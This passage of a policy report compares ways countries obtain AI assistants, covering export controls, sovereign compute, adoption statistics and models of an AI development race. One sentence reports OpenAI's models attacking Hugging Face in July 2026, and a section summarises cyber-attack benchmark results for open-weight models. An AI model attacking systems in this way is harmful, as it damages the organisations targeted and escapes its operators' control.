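The US government also defends American companies against EU regulators. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under the DMA, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. A regulator with 36 evaluators must therefore consider the risk of a trade dispute, as well as a legal challenge from the developer, when it decides whether to block an American model. A smaller country would have less bargaining power, since a developer would lose little by leaving its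 market.

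## How countries without a leading developer get assistants

Few governments can make a leading developer change its product, but all of them can choose how their people get assistants. They can rely on rented services that run abroad, run open-weight models on local chips, or build national capacity, perhaps including a model of their own. Most countries will want some combination, because renting is the cheapest option but also the easiest for a foreign government to cut off.

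| | Rented foreign service | Open-weight model on local chips | Nationally trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cents per task | About $3 million of hardware for one of the largest models | Millions of dollars to adapt an open model, billions to keep up with the frontier |
| Quality | The best on sale in that country | About four months behind the best | Usually further behind, but sometimes better in local languages |
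| Time to start | Days | Months if the chips are not there yet | Years |
| Who can stop it at short notice | The developer and its government | Nobody abroad, once the weights and chips are in the country | Nobody abroad, once the chips are in the country |
| Who can withhold the next version | The developer and its government | The developer, its government and chip exporters | Chip exporters |

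### Renting a service

Renting access to an assistant is usually the best option for a clinic or a small ministry. Penda paid about four cents a patient and started without buying any chips.

In June 2026, customers who used Anthropic's models through different cloud platforms all lost them at the same time, because the US order applied to the developer rather than the platforms, Woodward and Rogoyski note. Buying one model from two sellers gives no protection against such an order. They advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably one from each of the two producer countries, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. Australia and Taiwan, which bar DeepSeek from government systems, could only partly follow this advice. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend contracts that guarantee notice before a service ends, but small customers will rarely get such a guarantee,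 and no contract overrides an export order.

### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July AISI, the British testing institute, put the lag on hacking tasks at four to seven months. It tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on narrow exercises and on longer attacks against simulated networks.

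A lag of a few months makes no difference to Penda, whose tool ran in 2025 on a model that OpenAI had released in May 2024. It matters more for work at the limit of what any model can do, where an average lag can be misleading. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a newer open-weight model than the two that AISI had tested. Besides the simulated break-in, the testers used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 recent flaws in V8, a program that runs code from web pages, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. But it never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code, while the most capable closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks.

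Kimi K3's score comes from a single benchmark, so its margin of error is wide. But the gap between zero and twenty is large enough to suggest that open models catch up on ordinary attacks well before they do on the hardest ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that part of the reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

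Open models can still help defenders. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used open-weight models to help fight off an attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026.

### Who uses open-weight models

Chinese developers now lead in this part of the market, though the available counts are partial. Their open-weight models account for most usage of the top models on OpenRouter. Researchers from Hugging Face and MIT found that Chinese models made up 17 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American models with about 16 per cent.

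Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one download can serve a whole country and an automated system can download the same model a thousand times without running it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a more direct measure, a survey of founders backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Nearly half the companies that responded ran most of their production work on open-weight models, mainly through American hosting companies or on their own hardware. However, the survey appeared in a letter lobbying for open models, and start-ups are unusually willing to change suppliers. None of these figures includes people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly.

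### A free download is not a free service

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under a licence that lets other companies run the model on their own infrastructure. If a health ministry downloaded the weights and compressed each parameter to 4 bits, the model might become slightly worse.

- The weights take up 2.8 trillion × 4 bits, or 1.4 terabytes.
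- An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 17.5 chips, which means at least 18.
- Servers usually hold eight chips each, so the ministry needs three servers with 24 chips.

That leaves about 500 gigabytes of working memory, where the model keeps its intermediate results for every user's text. Long documents and many simultaneous users would soon fill it. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips that work as a single unit. At New Carlisle's full cost of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, 64 chips cost $3.2 million, and they draw about 100 kilowatts.

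Spread over five years, that is $640,000 a year before the ministry pays for electricity or staff. At Penda's four cents a patient, the same money would rent GPT-4o for 16 million patients a year. Penda makes fewer than 3 million calls a year, so renting would be much cheaper even if every call were for a different patient. A national health service might see enough patients to justify the hardware. Smaller users could share it through a local hosting company, or run a smaller model that fits on a few chips.

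The supply of open models could also be restricted. China's draft export rules could delay future Chinese models, and in July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a defence of open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic made representations to policymakers that, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, argued the opposite. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves and keep enough chips to run them, because a foreign government can close a download site or hosting service as easily as an API.

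### Packages from Washington

The US government would rather sell other countries a complete American system. Its American SI Exports Program carries out an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's current term for AI. Under the program, groups of companies put together packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications.

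The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) counts 78 applications to export AI packages by the summer deadline. On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups it had selected. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that 19 companies lead these groups, because several lead more than one. *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export 'Super Intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) describes one package, in which Salesforce offers its cloud architecture and agents that run on its own or other companies' models. American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments and companies as options to choose from.

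Selected groups get government introductions, faster review of their export licence applications and priority referrals for federal financing. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) does not guarantee them a licence, loan or customer. All the listed benefits go to the sellers, and none protects a buyer from an order like the one of June 2026.

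The rules also limit what a buyer can choose. The department normally expects at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value to be American, and American owners must normally hold at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the model. An open-weight model from an allied country can qualify if an American company adapts and supports it, but Chinese open-weight models, subcontractors and local partners can't. In exceptional cases a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model, but only for its home country. A French developer could therefore supply the main model in a package for France but not in one for Senegal, unless its model qualified as an open-weight model with American support.

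Supporters see the program as a way to spread American standards along with American products. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that a supplier's values will spread with its technology, but also calls for consistent security rules to prevent diversion to China. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* points out that the US government can lower market barriers in ways that companies can't.

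Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, criticised the program's design before the first selections. They argued that it left the choice of markets to industry, gave companies little information about what foreign buyers wanted and would probably reward deals that would have happened anyway. They acknowledge that the deals that most need government support are also the most likely to fail commercially. They recommend that the program concentrate on undecided countries and let foreign buyers state their needs and choose among competing American bids. CNAS (2025) had already given similar advice about "swing markets".

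The department has partly answered this criticism. Since 30 November, companies have been able to seek support for a particular overseas deal and offer only the layers it requires. This suits a ministry that already has a data centre and needs only a model and someone to install it. But applications still come from companies, so a country that no American company has approached may be left out.

The State Department runs a related effort called Pax Silica, a set of economic-security agreements that began in 2025 and cover the supply chain behind AI, from minerals to chips. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the department added a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies. Membership is most useful to countries with something to contribute, such as minerals, manufacturing equipment or capital, and a poor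 country that only wants to buy assistants has less to bargain with.

### What China offers

China's most widely available offer is its open-weight models. A foreign city or company can adapt them without signing a deal, as Rio de Janeiro did with Qwen. Chinese companies also sell the infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* reports that Huawei and others have expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America.

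Huawei has trouble supplying enough AI chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei chips, then withdrew the statement a day later. Even that order would have been small by American standards, since in November 2026 the US government agreed to let Qatar alone buy up to 300,000 advanced chips. That is more than the 200,000 that the head of BIS thought Huawei could make in all of 2025. A government that chooses China today is therefore more likely to get good models than large numbers of chips, and it may end up running Chinese models on American hardware.

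### The Gulf deals

Gulf states have the money and energy to buy and run chips on a scale that most countries can't. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets out the terms of Qatar's purchase. Through 2028, up to 100,000 chips may go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. Qatar has to control physical and remote access and check customers' identities, and the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will monitor compliance.

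Under the assumptions of the earlier agent example, giving each of Qatar's roughly 3 million people an agent would take about 35,000 H100s. Even QAI's share is far more than that, so Qatar could use the rest to train models or sell computing power abroad. A Kenyan company might then rent chips in Doha instead of Virginia, but the US government would still set the conditions.

The United Arab Emirates has gone further. It has reportedly committed about $148 billion to AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it has developed the Falcon family of open-weight models. It also agreed with the United States on a framework for a five-gigawatt campus, which would have more than four times New Carlisle's power. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain plans to spend more than $100 billion and build 2,200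 megawatts of data-centre capacity on similar terms.

The United States can also tighten the conditions after a country has built its strategy around them. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns in its November rule that countries tolerating evasion could face new licence requirements, import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system, which would be expensive for a country with half-finished data centres.

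### What a state can own

Politicians often use *sovereign AI* to mean a national model, but a state can also own several other parts of the system, and owning each one protects against a different problem.

| Layer | What owning it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Shortages that keep data centres waiting | Power is useless for AI without chips |
| Chips | A foreign provider that withdraws or gives priority to richer customers | Replacements need a willing exporter |
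| Hosting | Loss of the international connection, and foreign access to records | A foreign operator may still answer to its own government |
| Model weights | Withdrawal of a running service | The developer may withhold later versions |
| Data | Poor performance in local languages, and loss of control over sensitive records | Good data don't make up for a weak model |
| Skills | Dependence on the seller to judge, repair or replace a system | Trained people may emigrate |

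Most of these cost far less than frontier training. Woodward and Rogoyski roughly estimate that a state starting with little would need tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to host government and other critical services domestically, a few million for each model it adapts to a national language, and tens of millions a year for testing and skills. The hosting figure fits the earlier example of a chat service for ten million people, which needed about $57 million of equipment and buildings.

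Britain, a wealthy middle power, has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030. A £1.1 billion hardware plan includes £750 million for a national supercomputer, also planned for 2030. Woodward and Rogoyski list both plans, and the sums may overlap. Another £500 million is for investment in British AI companies.

The main public machine today, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100, and draws about 5 megawatts. If it did nothing else, it could run the chat service in the earlier example for about 47 million people, or agents for fewer than half a million.

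A frontier training cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, at least 26 times as much power as Isambard-AI. Britain has funded hosting, domestic companies and a national open-weight model instead of trying to match that scale. Its AI Security Institute can also test foreign models before British organisations rely on them. These measures did not prevent British users from losing access to Fable 5 in June.

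Switzerland, with about 9 million people, has trained its own model. Its public supercomputer, Alps, has more than 10,000 chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's, though other scientists also use them. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one 80th of the number used for Grok 4. Apertus can't compete with the leading assistants, but Swiss institutions can inspect how its developers made it and keep running it whatever happens abroad.

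Few small states have a machine like Alps. Kenya is using its geothermal power to attract a data-centre campus with foreign partners, but the campus will still depend on foreign hardware and platforms. Other countries pool their resources. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 processors each, though together they would have fewer than the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski attribute to Colossus 2.

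### Whether local data centres end the dependence

Critics of sovereign AI object that a country whose data centres are full of American chips still depends on the United States. The CNAS index supports this objection, since about 70 per cent of the projects it tracks involve a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. CNAS concludes that countries that build data centres to escape American clouds mostly become dependent on the United States in another way.

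The objection is right about the long run, but losing access to a model takes effect faster than losing access to new chips. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours. A country cut off from new chips can keep using its old ones for years if nobody can switch them off remotely and it can find spare parts, which gives it time to negotiate or find another supplier. It has less protection if an American company operates the data centre.

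Woodward and Rogoyski, whose paper has not been peer reviewed, propose a layered strategy. A state would negotiate guarantees of access, host some models at home, keep open-weight models in reserve, share larger facilities with its neighbours, train its own specialists and maintain basic cybersecurity. They want the guarantees to include published criteria for any restriction, advance notice, exceptions for allies and some form of remedy.

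A state can't buy itself guaranteed access to another country's AI models, and it has historical reasons to doubt promises of access. The United States once degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Europe could eventually finish Galileo because a navigation system has a fairly stable purpose, whereas a national AI model that matches the leading models today needs replacing within months.

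The strategy's other weakness, which Woodward and Rogoyski partly concede, is that it generalises from one interruption of less than three weeks. If June 2026 proves exceptional, a state that buys large reserves of hardware will have paid a lot for chips that age quickly. The cheaper layers are easier to justify, because trained staff, good local data and tested fallbacks are useful even if nobody cuts off a service. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a state with little money to get more protection today from basic security for critical infrastructure than from training a model.

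## Why access does not always lead to use

A country can have a reliable supply of AI assistants that most of its people do not use. The United States has most of the world's AI chips and several of the leading developers, but Microsoft estimates that two thirds of working-age people there used no generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, compared with about a quarter in the United Arab Emirates.

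### How far assistants have spread

Worldwide, 18.8 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, one percentage point more than in the first, according to Microsoft figures published on 21 September 2026 and reported in Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3 per cent, followed by Singapore with 64.3. The United States stayed 21st with 33.0 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

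Microsoft groups richer countries as the Global North and poorer ones as the Global South.

| Period | North, % | South, % | Gap, points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in use between the North and the South grew by 1.5 percentage points in early 2026. Microsoft describes use in the North as growing more than twice as fast as in the South, which is true in percentage points. Because the North started from a higher figure, the proportional rates were closer, at 11 per cent in the North and 9 per cent in the South. In the second quarter, use grew slightly faster in the South in proportional terms, though rounding could explain the difference. Use in poorer countries is growing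 at nearly the same proportional rate from a lower start, so the gap in points will keep widening until growth in richer countries slows.

OpenAI's figures look better for poorer countries. In September 2025, the company reported that ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. But that growth started from a very small base, and the figures cover only one product.

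### How Microsoft makes its estimate

Microsoft observes AI use mainly on Windows computers and has to estimate the rest. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe the calculation. With invented numbers, it works like this:

- In some country, 30 per cent of Windows users visit AI sites and half of working-age people have a computer, so 15 per cent use AI on a computer.
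- Phones produce 1.2 times as much web traffic there as computers do, so Microsoft assumes that 18 per cent use AI on a phone.
- Microsoft treats the two habits as unrelated, so it puts the overlap at 15 per cent of 18, or 2.7 per cent.
- The estimate is 15 + 18 − 2.7, or about 30 per cent.

Misra and colleagues say that the real overlap is probably larger and that this could make the estimate slightly too high. The error could be bigger than that, because if everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the figure in the example would be only 18 per cent.

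Many people, particularly in parts of Europe, refuse to send Microsoft their data. Where fewer people than average agree, Microsoft combines the country's measured rate of AI use with the world average. If the share who agree is half the average, the two rates get equal weight. For example, if 40 per cent of a country's observed users visited AI sites and the world average were 20 per cent, the country would count as 30 per cent. As a result, countries with unusual rates look closer to average, and EU countries are harder to compare.

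Data on AI use are thin for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Eight East African countries share one regional estimate, so it can't show whether Ugandans use AI more than Tanzanians do. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft tracked 19 tools and counted a single visit as use. The list leaves out Doubao, ByteDance's very popular Chinese assistant.

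ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that Microsoft plans to widen the measure in its next edition, which should raise China's figure in particular. China has nearly a quarter of the Global South's working-age people, assuming Microsoft counts it there. Even if actual use stayed the same, a ten-point rise in China's figure would narrow the gap between North and South by more than two points, about as much as it has widened since late 2025.

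Microsoft's world total is at least plausible. Its figure of 15.1 per cent for the first half of 2025 comes to about 800 million people, and OpenAI reported 700 million weekly ChatGPT users that July.

Microsoft also has a commercial interest in how governments read the ranking. Zawya's *Microsoft AI Diffusion Report highlights the UAE’s continued progress in AI adoption*, a company press release, praises the Emirates for long-term investment and mentions Microsoft's $15.2 billion commitment there. Microsoft has published its formula and country data, and it ranks its home market 21st, so there is no obvious sign that it has adjusted the numbers to suit itself. Its advice to invest in digital infrastructure and skills deserves more suspicion, because it sells cloud services and runs training programmes.

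### Chips at home do not create users

Having more chips in a country does not mean that more of its people use assistants. The United States has about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute but is not near the top for use. Hungary has a tiny fraction of that compute, yet its rate of use is slightly higher than the United States', at 33.3 per cent, according to Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026). Hungarians can use ChatGPT over the internet regardless of where OpenAI's chips are.

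The Emirates are investing heavily in data centres, but 59.4 per cent of their working-age people already used AI in the first half of 2025, before any of the planned five-gigawatt campus was running. A few countries are too small a sample to establish how closely chips and AI use are related in general, but they show that AI can be widely used in a country with little compute of its own, and that a country can have a great deal of compute without wide use.

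The Emirati government has promoted AI more actively than most governments. The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026) reports that 35,000 government employees in Abu Dhabi have access to Microsoft Copilot, that state schools teach AI from kindergarten and that the government wants agents to deliver half of federal services within two years. These programmes can directly explain little of the UAE's lead in adoption, because the 35,000 employees are less than half a per cent of its working-age population and most schoolchildren are below working age. The government's enthusiasm may still persuade employers and parents to use AI.

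The method could also explain part of the lead. Microsoft estimates access by dividing the number of computers by the number of people, so an office worker with two laptops makes up for a labourer with none. That could inflate the access figure in a country with many low-paid migrant workers.

### Income, connections and language

Richer countries generally use AI more. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between GDP per person and AI use, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Part of this correlation comes from their formula for AI use, which includes computer ownership, and computer ownership rises with income. Anthropic's Economic Index avoids that problem by counting use of the company's own assistant, Claude. Its September 2025 edition found that Claude use per working-age person was about 0.7 per cent higher for each 1 per cent increase in GDP per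 person. But Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and Claude's users are a small and unusual group.

Microsoft's early-2026 data give a rough idea of how much of the gap between North and South comes from infrastructure:

| | North, % of people | South, % of people |
|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1 | 88.9 |
| Use the internet | 90.1 | 65.7 |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1 | 48.2 |
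| Use generative AI | 27.5 | 15.4 |

Among internet users, about 31 per cent used AI in the North and 23 per cent in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and its new internet users took up AI at the same rate as its existing ones, use there would rise from 15.4 to about 21 per cent. That would close nearly half of the 12.1-point gap with the North. Matching the North's digital skills as well would close almost 60 per cent of it. The true effect is probably smaller, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and older than those already connected. Electricity alone accounts for little of the difference, though internet access depends on it.

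Language explains some of the rest. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compares countries whose main language has very little text online with other countries. AI use was 9.9 per cent in the first group and 21.3 per cent in the second. Adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age reduced the difference to 2.1 percentage points, about a fifth of the first group's use.

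That estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 4 to 38 per cent of the group's use, and two of the four statistical methods gave results consistent with zero. The comparison also assigns each country only one language. It classes Chad as well served because French is an official language there, although many Chadians don't speak it. Such errors could hide part of the effect.

Some people get around the language barrier by writing in English. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) found that where models handled the local languages poorly, a disproportionate share of conversations with a free chatbot were in English. A country's total usage may therefore hide a divide between people who know English and those who don't.

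South Korea's AI adoption rate rose from 25.9 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 per cent a year later. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* reports that Microsoft attributes the first part of that rise to three developments. Newer models did much better on the Korean university entrance test, where GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. The government announced $1.2 billion for AI education, and a fashion for cartoon-style images made with ChatGPT brought in millions of new users. These developments happened close together, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

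Microsoft credits DeepSeek's free chatbot with removing a financial barrier. But where DeepSeek is strongest suggests that availability matters at least as much as price. EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world* puts DeepSeek's market share in late 2025 at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and about 43 per cent in Russia. OpenAI also has a free version of its chatbot, but doesn't offer the chatbot in any of these countries.

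People in poorer countries trust AI more on average, so distrust can't explain why they use it less. It may help explain low use in some rich countries. Misra and colleagues suggest public attitudes, education, regulation and workplace adoption as possible reasons why the United States and Denmark use AI less than their incomes would predict.

People in richer and poorer countries also use assistants for different things. Daepp and Slaughter found that schooling was the most common use in most countries, especially poor ones, while leisure use rose with income. Blu Radio reports a similar pattern in Copilot's records, with homework overrepresented in the South and shopping research in the North. Two countries with the same percentage of users may therefore get very different things from AI.

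### From people to firms

Firms have been slower than individuals to adopt AI. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. The survey counts a five-person plumbing company the same as a national bank, so it is a poor guide to how many workers have AI at their jobs. Employees may also use a chatbot at work that their employer hasn't adopted.

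Large companies are further along in adopting AI. McKinsey, a consulting firm, found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit hardly changed and was still below two fifths. The new agents may still be useful, because companies pay for them before they see the savings, and competition can lead companies to pass the gains on to customers. Managers also have trouble telling how much profit came from AI. Even so, adoption figures can't be used to measure how much companies benefit.

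Microsoft's survey of 20,000 workers who use AI, in ten countries, offers a partial explanation. Világgazdaság reports that the benefits workers perceived were more than twice as strongly linked to company culture, support from managers and talent management as to workers' own attitudes and behaviour. The survey relies on workers' impressions, and workers at well-run companies may simply be happier with everything. But the result fits Penda's experience with coaching.

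### Invention or diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that this slow spread through ordinary firms matters more to national power than being first to invent. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, can improve production in almost every industry, so they don't fit the usual account in which a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting its profits. Most of the gain comes decades after the invention, once ordinary firms have reorganised their work around it. To get this gain, a country needs many competent engineers more than a few brilliant ones.

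Ding supports the argument with history. Germany led in chemicals around 1900, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standardised parts through its factories. Japan led in parts of electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. It didn't, Ding argues, because American firms used computers across more of the economy.

If Ding is right, the United States should worry more about the 78 per cent of firms that don't use AI than about losing a few months of its lead over China. The Emirates' first place in Microsoft's figures would also matter little, because his argument is about how industries produce things, and a homework question counts the same as a redesigned factory in those figures.

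The history of electricity may be a poor guide to AI, because AI could give a few users power without spreading through the economy. An intelligence agency with a small staff could use a strong hacking model such as GPT-6.2 Astra. AI companies also use agents to develop their next models, so the leader could pull further ahead while most firms are still deciding what to buy.

So far, the best Chinese and open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier. For hacking, the objection to Ding's argument is still persuasive, because attackers can do damage with even a short lead, and wide use adds little. Ding's argument is stronger for economic power, since a country's firms can't become more productive with tools they don't use.

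### What export controls could change

Export controls don't restrict Americans' use of AI, so they can't explain why two thirds of working-age Americans don't use it. Lifting the controls also wouldn't connect a Ugandan village to the internet, teach people digital skills or persuade a manager in Ohio to reorganise an office.

A shortage of chips is not what keeps most people in poorer countries from using a chatbot either. Raising use in the Global South to the North's rate of 28.8 per cent would add about 530 million users. Under the assumptions used earlier for a national chat service, serving them would take about 61,000 H100s at average load, less than a tenth of the computing power at New Carlisle. American companies could supply that computing power from abroad without exporting any chips.

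Controls on models can change which assistant people use, as DeepSeek's share in Cuba suggests. A short interruption to one model may not show up in the usage figures. Worldwide use, for example, rose in the quarter when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. If a government cut off every American assistant, the effect would be larger, especially for people whose language the remaining models handle badly.

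Chip controls would matter much more if those 530 million people wanted to use agents. If they used 100 times as many tokens, they would need about 6 million H100s, or nearly nine sites the size of New Carlisle. A shortage on that scale would not show up in Microsoft's count of users, which doesn't measure how much each person uses an assistant.

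## Five scenarios for how assistants spread

Whether most people get agents or only chatbots depends partly on decisions that developers and governments have yet to make. Rivalry drives many of those decisions. A developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government that slows its own developers may fear that foreign developers will overtake them.

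### Why rivals race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

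A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

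s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 per cent.

If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader can see how close the runner-up is. It takes just enough risk to stay ahead, and its safety level equals its lead divided by e, again up to 1. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for μ = 1.5:

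| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, half the enmity | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Teams that know nothing all take the same moderate precautions, while better-informed teams can tell when they need to take more risk. Full knowledge is slightly safer than private knowledge when enmity is low, but ignorance is safest in every row.

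Unlike the teams in this model, a government can deny its rival chips. This increases its own lead, which allows more caution, but it probably also increases enmity. Since the leader's safety in the model is its lead divided by enmity, a control that doubles both leaves safety unchanged. The model also leaves out bargaining, though Armstrong and colleagues mention that friendlier teams could agree to take fewer risks than they would choose alone.

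Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds time and a rule that binds every company. In the model, three AI companies pass through a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each gains by finishing first, but a catastrophe would ruin all three, so each ignores most of the danger it adds. In Gan's main example, the racing companies take 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint gains, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4 per cent.

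Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He adjusted the strength of the contest until the companies raced at the speed he had assumed, so these numbers are not forecasts.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 study, players chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one in five chance of being the last. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. If governments behave the same way, chip controls could make the country they hold back less careful, but a game among individuals is weak evidence about governments.

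Supporters of racing describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, mainly because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Secrecy lowers the risk in the 2013 model, but a treaty works only if each side can see what the other is doing. Partial openness could be worse than either full secrecy or full openness if both sides learn enough to be frightened but too little to verify an agreement.

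### A few suppliers ration the best assistants

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast by the AI Futures Project, written as a story. In it, an American company keeps its strongest agents for its own research and later sells the public a smaller, cheaper version. China steals the weights of one model, and the US government becomes more involved over time.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recommend some rationing. They want governments to guard AI chips and the weights of dangerous models much as they guard material for nuclear weapons. They rely on deterrence between great powers, because a state that tried to dominate through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

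Rationing makes sense if a small lead is very valuable, for example because a company's agents speed up its research and extend the lead. It lasts only if the leaders can keep their weights secret and nobody else soon builds something as good. The main limit on access is the developer's refusal to provide its best model, backed by orders like the one of June 2026, so a Kenyan hospital could have all the chips it wanted and still not get that model.

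If assistants are heading this way, the gap between the models developers use themselves and the ones they sell should widen. Lists of approved customers should also spread from hacking to other work, such as biology or AI research.

Anthropic and OpenAI already ration their strongest hacking models in this way. Otherwise, anyone in a supported country can buy models close to the best. Developers have strong reasons to sell, because they spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute and could lose customers to competitors if they withhold their best models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is holding back a much better model, so this evidence doesn't rule out rationing.

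Another difficulty with deterrence through sabotage is that states need to know how far their rivals have got before deciding to act, and in the 2013 model such knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could reply that the threat of sabotage reduces what a team can gain by racing, an effect the model doesn't include.

### Two blocs, each with its own chips, models and clients

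The American and Chinese governments both argue for steps that would split the world into two blocs, though few people recommend that outcome. Washington offers foreign buyers complete American systems. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the group's members, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He aimed to give developing countries an alternative to expensive Western systems.

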